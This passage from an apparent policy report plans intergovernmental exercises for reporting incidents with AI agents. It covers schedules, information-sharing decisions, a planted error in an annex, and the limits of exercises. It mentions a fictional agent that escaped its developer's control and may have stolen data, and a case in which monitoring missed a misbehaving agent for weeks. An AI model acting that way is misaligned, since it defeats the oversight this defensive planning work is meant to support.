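| 11:20 | Hour 62 | A journalist asks all three governments whether the agent stole survey answers; they agree on a public summary | Contradictions |
| 11:50 | Day 7 | Two experts, who have been reading a prepared annex since 10:30, advise States B and C | Whether they find a planted error |
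| 12:10 to 13:00 | None | Teams compare the versions and discuss what went wrong | Changes to make, with a name and date for each |

At 11:00, State B should give the contractor the list of accounts. It can give the hospital the network addresses and the sign-in pattern, but not the list of accounts. A team that refuses both requests has misunderstood the labels as badly as one that grants both in full.

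The planted error in the annex is that the agent appears to open a file before it has signed in. The likely explanation is a wrong clock, but a reader who misses the error has probably accepted State A's account without checking it. If neither expert finds the error, the arrangement may need different readers, or the annex may need a clearer timeline.

Every exercise message, including those in the night test, should have "EXERCISE" at the top, because an official who mistakes one for a real warning might shut down a public service. The IAEA keeps a separate website for exercises and reports that the agency and its member states used the site for more than 28 exercises in about a year.

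A team that misses a pass mark should repeat that part of the exercise within three months. Repeating the whole morning would take more time and teach people less, because everyone would already know the scenario.

A close ally is the best partner for a first exercise. Rivals could begin with monthly test messages and a single imaginary warning, and add the annex later. They should use invented computer systems throughout, since an exercise based on a real tax office could reveal that office's weaknesses to the other side.

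### What an exercise cannot show

An exercise starts when somebody discovers the incident, so it can't show whether a developer's monitoring would miss a misbehaving agent for weeks, as OpenAI's did in the Medicare case. Companies need to test that separately, for example by running a deliberately misbehaving agent in an isolated system and checking whether the monitoring staff notice.

Exercise results will also overstate how prepared participants are. The IAEA sensibly shares its schedule in advance so that more countries can take part, but people who know the date can clear their diaries and reread the procedures. In a real emergency, the only official who understands the labels may be unavailable.

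The most important limit of exercises is that they cannot test whether a government will report honestly in a crisis. State A loses nothing by admitting that its developer lost control of an agent when the incident is fictional. In a real crisis, a rival government might delay its report, leave out its own role or send a false report, even if its staff followed every procedure they had practised. More practice would probably not have helped when calls between Washington and Beijing went unanswered in 1999 and 2001.

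How governments behave between exercises is better evidence of whether the arrangement will work than the exercises themselves. If a government keeps answering test messages during a trade dispute, it is at least willing to keep the channel open when relations are bad. Voluntarily reporting a small incident that it could have hidden is stronger evidence still.

Partners can compare such reports with incidents they learn about from companies, researchers and the press. The IAEA learned of 178 suspected or actual nuclear and radiological events in 2024, from national authorities or through media reports and earthquake alerts. An AI arrangement should count the incidents from each route separately, so that its members can see how often governments come forward themselves.

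A government risks little by admitting a near miss, so a good record on small incidents would be weak evidence of how it would handle a serious one. State B should therefore check the symptoms State A reports against its own records every time, however well State A did in the last exercise.
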